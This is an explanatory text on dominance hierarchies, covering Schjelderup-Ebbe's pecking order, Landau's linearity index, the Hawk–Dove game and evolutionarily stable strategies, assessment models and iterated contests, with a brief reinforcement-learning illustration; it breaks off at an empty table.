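# Contest Models of Dominance Hierarchies and Their Emergence Among Artificial Agents

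## What a dominance hierarchy is and how it is measured

A dominance hierarchy is a settled ranking of the members of a group. When two of them want the same food, perch or mate, one gives way, usually without a fight. Biologists first described such a hierarchy in farmyard hens and have since found versions of it in nearly all animal societies, including human ones. Game theorists have studied animal contests since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have let simulated animals, learning programs and language models compete, which lets them study how little an agent needs for a hierarchy to form.

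The Norwegian Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe began studying hens as a child. According to Strauss, Curley and colleagues (2022), in *The centennial of the pecking order*, he was ten when he started recording who pecked whom at feeding time. He had learned to tell the birds apart and found that he could rank them, with a "despot" at the top that pecked all the others and a hen at the bottom that all the others pecked. His 1922 paper called this a *Hackliste*, a pecking order. If hen A pecked hen B, B did not peck back. As Holme (2022) retells it in *Universality out of order*, two hens seemed to settle which would peck the other when they first met, and this held unless some rare incident reversed it, though A was not necessarily the stronger, bigger or older bird. Schjelderup-Ebbe thought that "momentary courage or luck" often decided it.

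Why does a hen who lost her first fight by bad luck keep yielding, when she would have a fair chance of winning a second fight and could gain food by it?

A hen's yielding to a higher-ranking bird can last. In 1932 Masure and Allee, two biologists at the University of Chicago, repeated the observations on Brown Leghorns. In 60 days of watching 13 young hens, they did not see one pair change places (*The social order in flocks of the common chicken and the pigeon*, 1934). Higher-ranking hens ate food out of the bills of lower-ranking ones, who did not resist. The young cockerels in the next pen fought more, and their order was less stable. The second-ranking cockerel regularly pecked even the top bird, until a rival's peck closed his left eye and he retreated. Masure and Allee took him out for two weeks. When he returned with his eye healed, every other cockerel dominated him, including one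 they had never seen peck another bird. He hid under a shelf and never tried to regain his position. Masure and Allee could not say whether the defeat, the injury or the absence had caused the change.

### Three meanings of dominance

A contest, here, is an encounter in which two individuals want the same thing and each can either press its claim or give it up. In game theory, playing hawk means escalating to a fight, and playing dove means yielding if the other escalates. A dominance relationship is a stable pattern in which one member of a pair plays hawk and the other plays dove. *The concept and definition of dominance in animal behaviour* (Drews, 1993) reviewed the many definitions then in use and arrived at a similar one, in which the same member of a pair wins repeated contests and the other yields by default instead of escalating. A dominance hierarchy is the set of all such relationships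 in a group.

Under this definition, dominance is a property of pairs. An individual's rank only summarizes where it stands in its relationships, so the same hen could rank first in one flock and last in another. Biologists took a while to agree on this. Mid-twentieth-century primatologists often used access to food or mates as a proxy for dominance, and then found, as Strauss and colleagues recount, that aggression, mating and feeding were often uncorrelated.

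People use "dominance" to mean three different things, and an argument about where dominance comes from can go wrong if they switch between these meanings.

A dominance hierarchy is a pattern of contest outcomes in which some individuals reliably beat others. An observer can establish the pattern by recording who wins, but this record does not show what causes it. Animals that assessed each opponent afresh and retreated from larger ones would produce the same pattern without remembering past contests. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, describe models of this kind and others in which earlier wins and losses matter.

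Dominance can also mean a rule that an individual carries from one meeting to the next for treating particular opponents. *Dominance and Territoriality*, a symposium paper on birds, says that definitions based on how individuals change their behaviour towards an opponent because of past encounters with it are among the most useful. Such a rule requires telling opponents apart, which hens can do. Stanford University's *Dominance Hierarchies* mentions one that recognised 27 others. Groeneveld, Brat and colleagues report that in flocks of about 40, hens recognise one another less easily, the order takes longer to settle, and departures from a linear order appear. This would be expected if the order depends on hens remembering one another.

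The third meaning is a drive, a tendency to value aggression or rank for itself, beyond what it wins. Schjelderup-Ebbe believed in this drive and wrote of the "satisfied pecking-lust" on a despot's face. The pecking records are poor evidence either way. In the Chicago flock, the second-ranked hen pecked her inferiors more than the top hen did, so a higher rank need not mean a greater appetite for pecking. The top cockerel delivered about half of all the pecks in his pen, but he could also peck most safely, so the count can't show whether he enjoyed pecking or just risked little by it.

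### Games and stable strategies

Much of the theory treats a contest as a game, meaning any situation in which what one party gets depends on what the other does. A payoff matrix lists the results. Suppose two goats meet head-on on a mountain ledge, and each must keep to its own left or its own right. If both keep left, or both keep right, they pass and each gains 1. If they choose differently they collide and gain nothing. The entries are the payoffs to the goat choosing the row:

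| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0 | 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. "Both keep left" and "both keep right" are both equilibria, because a goat that switched sides alone would earn 0 instead of 1. In a third equilibrium, each goat picks a side by tossing a coin. Against a coin-tosser, left and right both earn ½ on average, so neither goat can gain by changing.

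Biologists need something stricter, because animals inherit strategies as well as choose them, and the payoffs are offspring. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that, once common, no rare alternative can displace by natural selection. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species so seldom fight to serious injury. Leimar and McNamara state it in two lines. Write W(x′, x) for the reproductive success of a rare individual playing x′ in a population that plays x. Then x\* is an ESS if, for every alternative x′:

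- W(x′, x\*) ≤ W(x\*, x\*), which is the Nash condition;
- wherever those two are equal, W(x′, x′) < W(x\*, x′), so that an alternative which does as well while rare does worse once it starts to meet itself.

Keeping left is stable because a rare right-keeper in a population of left-keepers earns 0 while everyone else earns 1. Tossing a coin to choose a side is not stable. A rare left-keeper among coin-tossers earns ½, the same as they do, but two left-keepers who meet earn 1 each, while a coin-tosser who meets a left-keeper still earns ½, so left-keepers spread. The population ends up with a rule of the road, even though left is no better than right. Such a rule is a convention, which is one of several stable ways to settle an encounter and persists because each side expects the other to follow it. A hen's yielding to another hen might be partly a convention.

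A population that meets the ESS condition will stay where it is, but a population that starts elsewhere may have no way to evolve to that state. For traits that vary by degrees, Leimar and McNamara therefore also require that selection push a slightly displaced population back.

### Learning from reward

Selection works over generations. A single agent can arrive at a settled way of behaving within its own lifetime by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After it acts it receives a reward, a number that says how well things went. An update then changes the policy, so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Take a program that keeps, for each opponent, an estimate of what a challenge earns. Each estimate starts at 0, and after every challenge the program moves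 it a tenth of the way towards the reward it actually got. Yielding always earns 0, and the program yields whenever its estimate for a challenge is below that. One lost fight with a reward of −10 brings the estimate to −1. From then on the program yields to that opponent, and since it no longer challenges, it never collects the evidence that might correct a piece of bad luck. (For this reason designers usually make such programs try a random action now and then.)

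This is one possible answer to the puzzle of the hens, and it doesn't require any of them to want rank. That holds if the designer rewards only food, because any hierarchy that forms is then a by-product of feeding, but a designer who rewards victory itself builds in the drive from the start. Leimar and McNamara point to recent biological models in which animals form hierarchies by mechanisms similar to reinforcement learning. They think this is more realistic than the older assumption that an animal calculates exact probabilities about every companion.

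### Measuring linearity

A hierarchy is linear when it contains no cycles, so that every member has a definite rank. Real groups sometimes do contain cycles. In the Chicago flock, 10 of the 13 hens had a definite rank, but the three that shared eighth place formed a cycle in which each pecked one of the other two and was pecked by the third.

The usual measure of how close a group comes is an index from Landau (1951), in *On dominance relations and the structure of animal societies*. For a group of N members, count for each one how many of the others it dominates, and call that its wins. The average is always (N − 1)/2. Then

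h = 12/(N³ − N) × Σ(wins − (N − 1)/2)²

The sum adds the squared differences between each member's wins and the average, and the factor in front scales the result so that a perfectly linear hierarchy gives 1. If all members have the same number of wins, h is 0. With four animals, the average is 1.5 and the factor is 12/60, or 0.2. Wins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give squared differences of 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 5, so h = 1. Wins of 3, 1, 1 and 1 describe one animal that dominates all the others and three that each dominate one of the other two in a circle. Their squared differences add up to 3, so h = 0.6.

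Is 0.6 high? That depends on what luck alone would produce. Suppose a coin toss settles each pair. A group of N has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(N(N−1)/2) equally likely results. Exactly N! of them are linear, one for each way of ranking the members. The chance of a perfect line is therefore N!/2^(N(N−1)/2). For four animals that is 24 out of 64, or 37.5%, and the full list is short:

| Wins | Results out of 64 | h |
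|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 24 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 24 | 0.2 |

The average of h over these 64 results is also 0.6, which matches Landau's general formula for equally matched animals, 3/(N + 1). An h of 0.6 among four animals is therefore no evidence of order, and even a perfectly linear hierarchy is weak evidence when it comes from a single group. Five separate groups of four, all linear, would be much stronger evidence, because that would happen less than 1% of the time if coin tosses decided every contest.

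The probability of forming a perfect line by chance falls fast as groups grow. For six members it is 720/32,768, or 2.2%, and for 13 it is about two in a hundred trillion. The Chicago hens had an h of about 0.99 despite their triangle, compared with an average of 0.21 expected by chance. The 11 cockerels had an h of about 0.85, but that figure depends on Masure and Allee's tentative placing of two pairs still unsettled after 70 days, and on their guess about a third pair whose order they never observed. *socialh*, a software package that ranks farm animals from their visits to feeding bins, follows the common practice of calling a hierarchy strongly linear when h exceeds 0.9. This threshold is harmless in a large flock, but a group of four would exceed it by chance three times in eight.

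Gaps in the data bias the index in the other direction, because pairs never seen competing lower it. Some researchers therefore look only at trios in which all three pairs have competed. If the winner in each pair were chosen at random, a quarter of these trios would be circular. Strauss and colleagues report that the actual share is consistently lower across species.

The index also treats a pair in which one member wins 51% of the time the same as a pair in which one member always wins. In most pairs of hens, one bird always wins, but the pigeons that Masure and Allee watched pecked back and forth, and in a group of seven females, 11 of the 21 pairs reversed rank at least once. One female who did not mate went from losing more often than she won to winning over five times as often as she lost within a few months. A high h does not show why a group is orderly, either. Landau doubted that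 differences in ability were enough to explain the order among hens, and Chase and Lindquist (2016) raise a similar doubt in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, with evidence from hens and cichlid fish.

Schjelderup-Ebbe thought despotism was part of all life. If he was also right about the pecking-lust, dominance is an inherited trait of evolved animals, and there is little reason to expect it in an agent without that ancestry. The rival view is that competition produces dominance in any agents that can learn or adapt, whether or not they care about rank.

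## The Hawk–Dove game and the cost of having no order

Many animals besides hens hold back when they compete. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together, but a buck will not strike when his rival turns away and exposes his side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, presented these cases as a puzzle. The winner of such a fight gains mates or territory, so one might expect natural selection to produce the deadliest weapons and the most ruthless fighters.

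As Leimar and McNamara summarize it, the ethologist Konrad Lorenz thought that animals limit their aggression towards their own kind so as not to endanger the survival of the species. But natural selection acts mainly between individuals. In a species of snakes whose males fight without biting, a male that bites would win the mates, and his sons would inherit the biting, regardless of the long-term effect on the species. Maynard Smith and Price thought that selection between whole groups worked only in rather special circumstances, and asked instead whether restraint could benefit the individual that shows it.

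### Five strategies in a computer

They simulated contests between two equally good fighters who take turns. At each turn an animal can use a conventional tactic such as wrestling, use a dangerous one such as biting, or retreat. Every dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, who then retreats. Winning is worth 60 points, a serious injury costs 100 and a scratch costs 2. Uninjured animals also earn up to 20 points for keeping the contest short. No animal remembers earlier contests. Maynard Smith and Price tried five strategies:

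- A mouse uses only conventional tactics and flees at the first dangerous move.
- A hawk uses only dangerous tactics, until it is injured or the opponent leaves.
- A bully attacks dangerously, but calms down if the opponent fights back and flees if it does so again.
- A retaliator fights conventionally and answers a dangerous move with another.
- A prober-retaliator does the same, but 5% of the time it tries a dangerous move unprovoked, and it keeps going if the opponent does not hit back.

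They ran 2,000 contests for each of the 15 possible pairings. The entries are the average payoffs to the strategy in the row:

| | vs hawk | vs mouse | vs bully | vs retaliator | vs prober-retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −19.5 | 80.0 | 74.6 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| **Mouse** | 19.5 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| **Bully** | 4.9 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| **Retaliator** | −22.3 | 29.0 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
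| **Prober-retaliator** | −20.1 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

Each column gives the average payoffs in a population made up almost entirely of one strategy. Among hawks, a hawk loses 19.5 points per contest while a mouse gains 19.5, so mice can invade a population of hawks. Among retaliators, no strategy earns more than the retaliator's own 29.0. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that the retaliator is an evolutionarily stable strategy and that animals fight with restraint because a reckless attacker gets hurt in return. Price once had a contract for a book on the Cold War, and Leimar and McNamara suspect that the retaliator came from theories of deterrence between nations, although the 1973 paper cites none.

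The retaliator fails the second of the two ESS conditions, because mice and retaliators all earn 29.0 whichever of the two they meet. Selection therefore doesn't stop mice from spreading by drift. Maynard Smith and Price noted that once mice make up more than 7% of the population, prober-retaliators do better than retaliators by exploiting them. In 1975 Gale and Eaves found that a mixture of hawks and bullies is also stable, which Maynard Smith and Parker accepted in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976). Using the figures in the table, the mixture would be about 58% hawks and 42% bullies. Both would average about 20.4 points, compared with 19.5 for the mouse, the next best strategy. The same weapons and prizes can therefore support either a restrained population or a violent one, and which one a species becomes may depend on its ancestors.

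### Hawk and dove

Maynard Smith and Parker set out the familiar version of the Hawk–Dove game, with only two strategies, in 1976. Leimar and McNamara point out that this version came after the 1973 paper, which often gets the credit. It drops the retaliator, so readers can see how much restraint the cost of fighting produces by itself.

Two equally good fighters want something worth V. If both play hawk they fight, and each wins half the time. The winner takes V and the loser pays C, so the average result is (V − C)/2. If only one plays hawk, it takes V and the dove leaves unhurt with nothing. Two doves settle the matter by a harmless display, which each wins half the time. The table gives the payoff to the animal in the row, first as a formula and then for V = 4 and C = 10:

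| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

If V is greater than C, hawk is the better move against either opponent, and everyone escalates. If C is greater than V, each move does better than the other when it is rare. A lone hawk among doves earns 4 while the doves earn 2 from one another, and a lone dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn −3 from one another. The population therefore settles at a mixture in which the two moves do equally well.

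To find that mixture, let p be the probability that an opponent plays hawk. The two moves then earn the same when

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

Multiplying both sides by 2 and collecting terms leaves V − pC = 0, so p = V/C. This is the mixed ESS. Every strategy earns the same against a population playing it, so its stability depends on the second ESS condition. Suppose a rare type plays hawk with some other probability q. Against this type, a normal member of the population earns (C/2)(V/C − q)² more than the type earns against itself. This difference is positive for any q other than V/C, so the rare type always does worse.

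With V = 4 and C = 10, animals play hawk 40% of the time. Both play hawk in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of meetings, and these end in fights. A hawk earns 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 on average, and a dove earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. One of the two animals always gets the prize, so the average would be 2 without fighting. One animal loses 10 in each fight, an average of 5 per animal, so injuries lower the average payoff by 0.16 × 5 = 0.8.

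This loss is the cost of having no order. In general it is V²/(2C), so it shrinks as fighting gets more dangerous. If C were 40, animals would play hawk only 10% of the time, fights would break out in 1% of meetings, and the average payoff would be 1.8. If C were 5, they would fight in 64% of meetings and average only 0.4. An order can therefore raise the average payoff most when C is only slightly larger than V.

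The 40% can come about in two ways. Every animal might escalate in a random 40% of its contests, or 40% of the animals might always escalate while the rest never do. Some pairs in the second population would seem to have a dominance relationship, since a permanent dove always gives way to a permanent hawk. But two permanent hawks would fight every time they met, no matter how often one of them had lost.

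### Who gains from an order

Suppose both animals in each pair can see a signal that marks which of them should yield. If both follow it, they never fight, and the average payoff rises from 1.2 to 2. But if the signal always picks the same animal to yield, the other gets 4 every time, while the one that yields gets 0, which is less than the 1.2 it would average with no order.

The subordinate animal yields because, if the other is certain to play hawk, yielding earns 0 and fighting earns an average of −3. It would be better off in a population with no order, but it can't get there by changing only its own behaviour. Even if it is unsure what its opponent will do, yielding is the better move whenever the chance of meeting a hawk is above V/C, here 40%. The dominant animal has no reason to switch either. As long as it expects the other to yield, playing hawk earns 4 and playing dove would earn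 2, so it doesn't need any special stubbornness or taste for winning to keep playing hawk.

This goes some way towards explaining Schjelderup-Ebbe's hens. A hen that lost her first fight by bad luck may well have an even chance in a second, but an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10 is a bad bet. She would have to expect to win more than C/(V + C) of her fights, or 71%, before fighting a committed hawk became better than yielding. (That figure covers one meeting. If a single win could reverse the relationship for good, she might do well to fight at worse odds.)

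The order persists because each animal is doing the best it can given what the other does. Explaining it by the higher average payoff would repeat Lorenz's mistake. Selection can still favour following the signal even though some followers get nothing. Maynard Smith and Parker assume that the genes for a strategy are independent of the role an animal lands in, so a gene for "take the prize if the signal favours you, otherwise yield" ends up in both roles equally often. Its carriers average 2 when they meet one another, even if some of them always yield.

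Such a gene can also spread when it starts out rare. In the population that plays hawk 40% of the time, a rare signal-follower earns 1.2, the same as everyone else. But two followers average 2 when they meet, while an animal that ignores the signal and plays hawk 40% of the time averages only 0.8 against a follower. Once followers are common, always playing hawk or always playing dove also does worse than following the signal. Formulas on a University of Maryland lecture slide give an unconditional hawk 0.5 against followers and an unconditional dove 1.

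### Settling a contest by an arbitrary cue

In this argument, the signal need not be related to fighting. Maynard Smith and Parker distinguish correlated from uncorrelated asymmetries. In a correlated asymmetry, the cue indicates which contestant has more to gain or has a higher resource-holding potential (RHP), meaning that it is more likely to win an all-out fight. In an uncorrelated asymmetry, the cue affects neither the value of the prize nor the likely winner. An example would be who found the food first, if that made no other difference. The outcome of an earlier fight could also serve as such a cue.

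An uncorrelated cue supports two opposite stable conventions, "the finder takes it" and "the latecomer takes it". Maynard Smith (1989) later remarked in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that it was almost as if animals could toss a coin to decide the winner.

Even a cue that correlates with fighting ability can work partly by convention. Funnel-web spiders competing for a web vibrate it early in the contest, which reveals any difference in their weights, and the lighter spider retreats. Maynard Smith reports that gluing a small lead weight to a likely loser's back can turn it into a winner, presumably without making it a better fighter. In theory, a convention could also favour the smaller animal. With V = 4 and C = 10, such a rule would be stable as long as the larger animal would win fewer than 71% of fights, because a larger animal that broke the rule would face an opponent committed to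 fighting, with too little chance of winning to justify the risk. Maynard Smith and Parker doubt that such paradoxical rules occur in nature. They show that when one contestant values the prize more, a population that starts out ignoring the difference will evolve towards a rule that gives that contestant the prize, and cannot evolve directly towards the reverse.

The best-known test of an arbitrary cue used ownership. Male speckled wood butterflies wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. When a second male arrives, the two spiral upwards together for a few seconds and the intruder leaves. In the summer of 1976, Nick Davies netted owners, waited for other males to settle in the empty patches and then released the original owners (interview in Sridhar 2018, *Revisiting Davies 1978*). The newcomer won every time, even if it had held the patch for only a minute or two. To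 check that netting had not weakened the owners, Davies released some onto empty patches, which they quickly reoccupied. In five cases he introduced a second male into an occupied patch without the owner noticing. When the two males eventually met, they fought far more intensely, as the convention would predict for two animals that both behave as owners.

Later work on the same species did not support this. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males fighting over sunlit patches in encounters that averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days. In other field observations that Leimar and McNamara describe, an owner that had left for a while usually won his patch back from the male that had moved in. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, experimented on two populations and concluded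 that ownership is not an arbitrary cue in this butterfly. They also ruled out the idea that owners win because the sun has warmed them. Their results suggested that the more aggressive males become owners and then keep winning partly because they have won before.

Davies now thinks he was too quick to see an arbitrary rule. He prefers the explanation that patches fell vacant so often that most males got one eventually, so none was worth a serious fight. V measures what an animal gains by winning the current contest instead of leaving it. If another patch will soon be free, V can be small even though having a patch matters a lot. His explanation is therefore compatible with *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly* (Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues, 2007), which found that owners got about twice as many matings as other males.

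Davies also objects, more generally, that if "owner wins" were purely arbitrary, "intruder wins" should work just as well, but under that rule every new arrival would evict the last and no animal would keep a territory. Ownership is also seldom arbitrary, since holding a place can change its value. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs removed pairs of birds from their territories and later released them. The longer the replacements had held a territory, the more likely they were to win against the returning birds.

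Kemp and Wiklund suspect that truly arbitrary settlement is rare or absent in the wild. This is a serious objection to the convention as an explanation of butterfly contests, but it does not affect the mathematics. Maynard Smith and Parker had already said they could give no example of a completely uncorrelated asymmetry. They claimed that a cue can settle contests without real differences between the contestants. A field biologist can hardly ever show that two animals are equal in every way that matters, but a programmer can make two simulated contestants identical.

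### When animals fight to the death

In some species contestants show no restraint. When a honeybee colony divides, the old queen leaves with some of the workers, and those that remain raise several young queens. According to *Self Assessment in Insects*, the first to emerge kills her rivals in the cells where they are developing. If several emerge together, they usually grapple and sting until only one is alive. *Fighting in fig wasps*, by Cook, Reuter and colleagues, reports that in many fig wasp species armoured, wingless males regularly fight to the death over the females inside a fig.

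The Hawk–Dove game can account for fights to the death if C is measured in lost reproduction. An animal that dies in a fight loses only the offspring it could have had after retreating. A young queen who retreats has no colony in which to lay eggs, and a wingless male in a fig has few other places to look for mates. For them C is close to zero and V is nearly all the reproduction they can expect, so V exceeds C and hawk is the best move even against another hawk. Such an animal would not yield to any signal, and two equal fighters in that position could not form a dominance relationship.

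Maynard Smith and Price had already found a version of this in their simulation. When they scored retreating unhurt as badly as a serious injury, as would be right for an animal that fights only once in its life, hawk became the best strategy. They found another exception when they raised the chance of injury from a single dangerous move from 10% to 90%, because the animal that struck first then usually won before the other could hit back. *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990) modelled contests in which an animal can either give up or die, and found that how the value of the prize compared with the value of the future was an important influence. Leimar and McNamara conclude that this comparison explains restraint better than the threat of retaliation does.

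*Testing Hamilton's rule with competition between relatives* (West, Murray and colleagues, 2001) compared fig wasp species and found no correlation between how much males fought and how closely related they were, although brothers might be expected to spare each other because they share many genes. Males fought less in species where they had more future opportunities to mate.

Weapons follow a similar pattern. Leimar and McNamara report that many lineages first had short, sharp and very dangerous weapons, and later evolved large ones that rivals use to judge each other or to push and wrestle. The oryx's awkward horns are less puzzling if a male gains more by testing his rival than by killing him. The stings of honeybee queens and the jaws of male fig wasps, however, have remained efficient at killing.

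## Repeated contests between unequal fighters

In the Hawk–Dove game as described so far, both animals fight equally well and may never meet again. Hens in a flock differ in size, age and health, and they meet every day. A weaker hen has more reason to avoid a fight, and a hen that will meet the same opponent hundreds of times may benefit from an early fight that helps her decide whether to fight that opponent again.

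### Judging an opponent's strength

The biologist Geoff Parker coined the term RHP in 1974 to separate an animal's ability to win an all-out fight from its motivation to keep fighting. The stronger of two animals can still lose if it cares less about the prize. *So we all choose our own assessment rules?* (Parker, 2019) restates his 1974 rule for which animal should withdraw. The rule divides the prize's value to each animal by the rate at which that animal loses value by fighting. This gives the time each animal could fight before its losses equalled the prize's value, and the one with the shorter time should withdraw. For example, if the prize is worth 4 to A, who loses 1 per minute, and 6 to B, who loses 2 per minute, A could fight for four minutes and B for only three. B should therefore withdraw, even though it wants the prize more.

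To follow this rule, B has to know something about A. Leimar and McNamara recount that Parker accepted Maynard Smith and Price's retaliator, but thought that the pushing and wrestling before a dangerous fight also served to show both animals who would win such a fight. The loser of a pushing match would probably lose a real fight too, so it does better to leave before it gets hurt. Dangerous fights should then break out mainly between animals so evenly matched that pushing and wrestling don't show which would win.

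Judging a rival by appearance would take less effort, but an animal can look stronger than it is, for example by raising its hair or feathers. Maynard Smith and Parker call this bluff. A display that takes a lot of effort is harder to fake. Red deer stags roar at each other at an increasing rate, and Grewal, Hall and colleagues (2018) explain in *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* that roaring uses the same chest muscles as fighting, so a stag that can keep up a high rate is probably a good fighter. But a stag can find out how fast his rival can roar only by roaring at a comparable rate himself, which exhausts them both. If neither stag retreats, they walk side by side, and then perhaps fight.

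In 1983 Enquist and Leimar developed a mathematical model of assessment called the sequential assessment game. Each bout of pushing or wrestling gives both animals a reading of their relative strength, with some error. Each animal averages its readings and gives up once the average indicates that it is sufficiently weaker. A single bad reading may be due to chance, so early in the contest only a very bad one should make an animal leave. The error in the average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of readings, so a pair that differs half as much in strength needs about four times as many bouts to be equally sure which animal is stronger.

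Enquist and Jakobsson (1986), in *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala*, tested this kind of prediction by letting pairs of cichlid fish of different weights interact. The closer the two weights were, the longer the fish fought and the more likely they were to escalate from tail beating to mouth wrestling. Leimar and McNamara also report that the model agrees with the order of the fish's tactics, in which less taxing displays that reveal little come first and more taxing, informative ones come later. In some other species, fights have no clear phases. A version of the model that includes dangerous fighting has matched observations more closely. Researchers successfully fitted it to contests between male bowl and doily spiders, including whether a contest ended with one spider giving up or with a lethal injury.

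The sequential assessment game assumes mutual assessment, meaning that each animal learns about its own strength relative to its opponent's. Critics find this unrealistic for many contests, in which an animal may learn mostly about its own condition or mostly about its opponent's. The cichlid result is limited evidence for mutual assessment, because fish that assessed only themselves could produce it too. If each fish ignored its opponent and fought for one minute per gram of its own weight, a 3-gram fish would give up against a 10-gram fish after three minutes, and a 9-gram fish would give up after nine. The closely matched pair would fight longer, though neither fish had assessed the other. A better test is to compare evenly matched heavy pairs with evenly matched light pairs. If fish assess only themselves, the heavy pairs should fight longer.

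Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa (2019) argue that these possibilities do not exclude each other. They place mutual assessment at the midpoint of a spectrum from judging only oneself to judging only the opponent, and think an individual's position on that spectrum can change even within one contest.

Parker and Rubenstein (1981), in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, modelled animals that can learn about each other only during a contest, at some loss of fitness. They found that selection favours short contests when fighting reduces fitness a lot compared with the value of the prize, when each round reveals a lot about fighting ability, and when the two animals differ greatly.

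### When the same two animals keep meeting

All of these models treat one contest at a time. A stag may need to assess the same rival repeatedly during a breeding season, because weeks of defending females with little time to eat can make a stag much weaker. But if strength stays about the same, an animal can remember how its last fights with an opponent went and avoid the next one.

Grewal and colleagues argue that a real fight can be worthwhile when the same animals meet repeatedly. An animal that wrongly accepts a subordinate position loses the meal in front of it and every later meal it could have won from that opponent. It should therefore be willing to risk more for good information than it would in a single meeting, and a fight gives better information than a display. This would explain why many groups of animals fight a lot when they first come together and then settle down.

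Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2020), in *Dominance, sharing, and assessment in an iterated Hawk–Dove game*, extended the idea by studying when two animals that meet repeatedly will share, keep fighting, or have one dominate the other. In their model, animals A and B play the Hawk–Dove game for many rounds. The resource is worth 1, and two doves share it equally.

In a fight, the stronger animal is more likely to win. If R_A and R_B are the two animals' RHPs, a convenient formula for A's chance of winning is

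p_A = R_A/(R_A + R_B)

An animal with three times its opponent's RHP would win 75% of their fights. The winner takes the resource but pays a cost c_W, because winning a fight can hurt too. The loser gets nothing and pays c_L. On average, a fight is therefore worth

- μ_A = p_A(1 − c_W + c_L) − c_L to A, and
- μ_B = 1 − c_W − p_A(1 − c_W + c_L) to B.

The payoffs for one round, with A's first, are:

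| | B plays dove | B plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays dove** | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| **A plays hawk** | 1, 0 | μ_A, μ_B |

Against a dove, playing hawk is always better in a single round, because it earns 1 instead of ½. Everything else depends on how each animal's fight payoff compares with 0, the payoff for yielding, and ½, the payoff for sharing. An animal whose fight payoff is below 0 should yield to a hawk. If its fight payoff is between 0 and ½, it should fight a hawk, but it would be better off if both shared. If its fight payoff is above ½, it prefers fighting to sharing.

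Hall and colleagues classify the possible games in this way, taking A as the stronger animal and borrowing names from game theory:

| Fight payoffs | Name | Equilibria in a single round |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 0 | Snowdrift | Either animal yields to the other, or both play hawk some of the time |
| B below 0, A between 0 and ½ | PD–Snowdrift | A plays hawk, B plays dove |
| B below 0, A above ½ | Deadlock–Snowdrift | A plays hawk, B plays dove |
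| Both between 0 and ½ | Prisoner's Dilemma (PD) | Both play hawk |
| B between 0 and ½, A above ½ | Deadlock–PD | Both play hawk |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they are both selfish. Snowdrift is more often called Chicken, but Hall and colleagues avoided that name to prevent confusion with the birds.

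### Four pairs of animals

Suppose winning a fight costs 0.1. The two animals' fight payoffs then depend on how unequal they are and on how much the loser suffers:

| Stronger animal's chance of winning | Cost of losing | Stronger animal's fight payoff | Weaker animal's fight payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.375 | −0.675 |
| 0.55 | 1.2 | −0.045 | −0.255 |
| 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.405 | 0.295 |
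| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.075 |

In the first pair, the stronger animal does better by playing hawk whatever its opponent does. The weaker animal loses 0.675 on average if it fights back and nothing if it yields. The only equilibrium is a dominance relationship with the stronger animal on top.

When the stronger animal wins only 55% of fights and a loss still lowers the payoff by 1.2, fighting leaves both animals worse off on average. Each should yield if it is sure that the other will play hawk, so the stronger animal could end up as the subordinate. The animals need some cue for agreeing on who yields, which could be strength or something else.

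If the penalty for losing is only 0.2, the same two animals are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single meeting, both would play hawk and average 0.405 and 0.295, although each would get ½ by sharing. If they meet repeatedly, sharing can last. For example, both animals might follow a strategy called Grim, playing dove until either one plays hawk and then playing hawk forever. If each round counts for 0.995 times as much as the one before, a steady 1 per round is worth about 200 in total, so sharing is worth about 100 to each animal. If the stronger animal instead plays hawk once while the other plays dove, it gets 1 in that round and averages 0.405 in the fights that follow, for a total of about 82, so it does better to keep sharing.

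Sharing works only because the weaker animal would really fight back. Once the stronger one plays hawk, the weaker one averages 0.295 by fighting and 0 by yielding, so it gains by carrying out its threat. When losing a fight carries a penalty of 1.2, the weaker of two nearly equal animals would average −0.255 per round by fighting back. It would do better to yield, and a stronger animal that knew this could take everything. A larger penalty for losing therefore favors dominance over sharing.

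The animals in the fourth pair fight every time they meet, rather than sharing or settling into dominance. The stronger animal averages 0.625 by fighting, more than its half share. The weaker one averages only 0.075, but that is more than the zero it would get by giving way. Neither can gain by being the only one to stop fighting.

The formulas also give the points at which one outcome replaces another, assuming that two animals share whenever they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and that the stronger one dominates whenever the weaker would lose by fighting. With c_W still at 0.1, they are:

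| Cost of losing | They share | They keep fighting | The stronger dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
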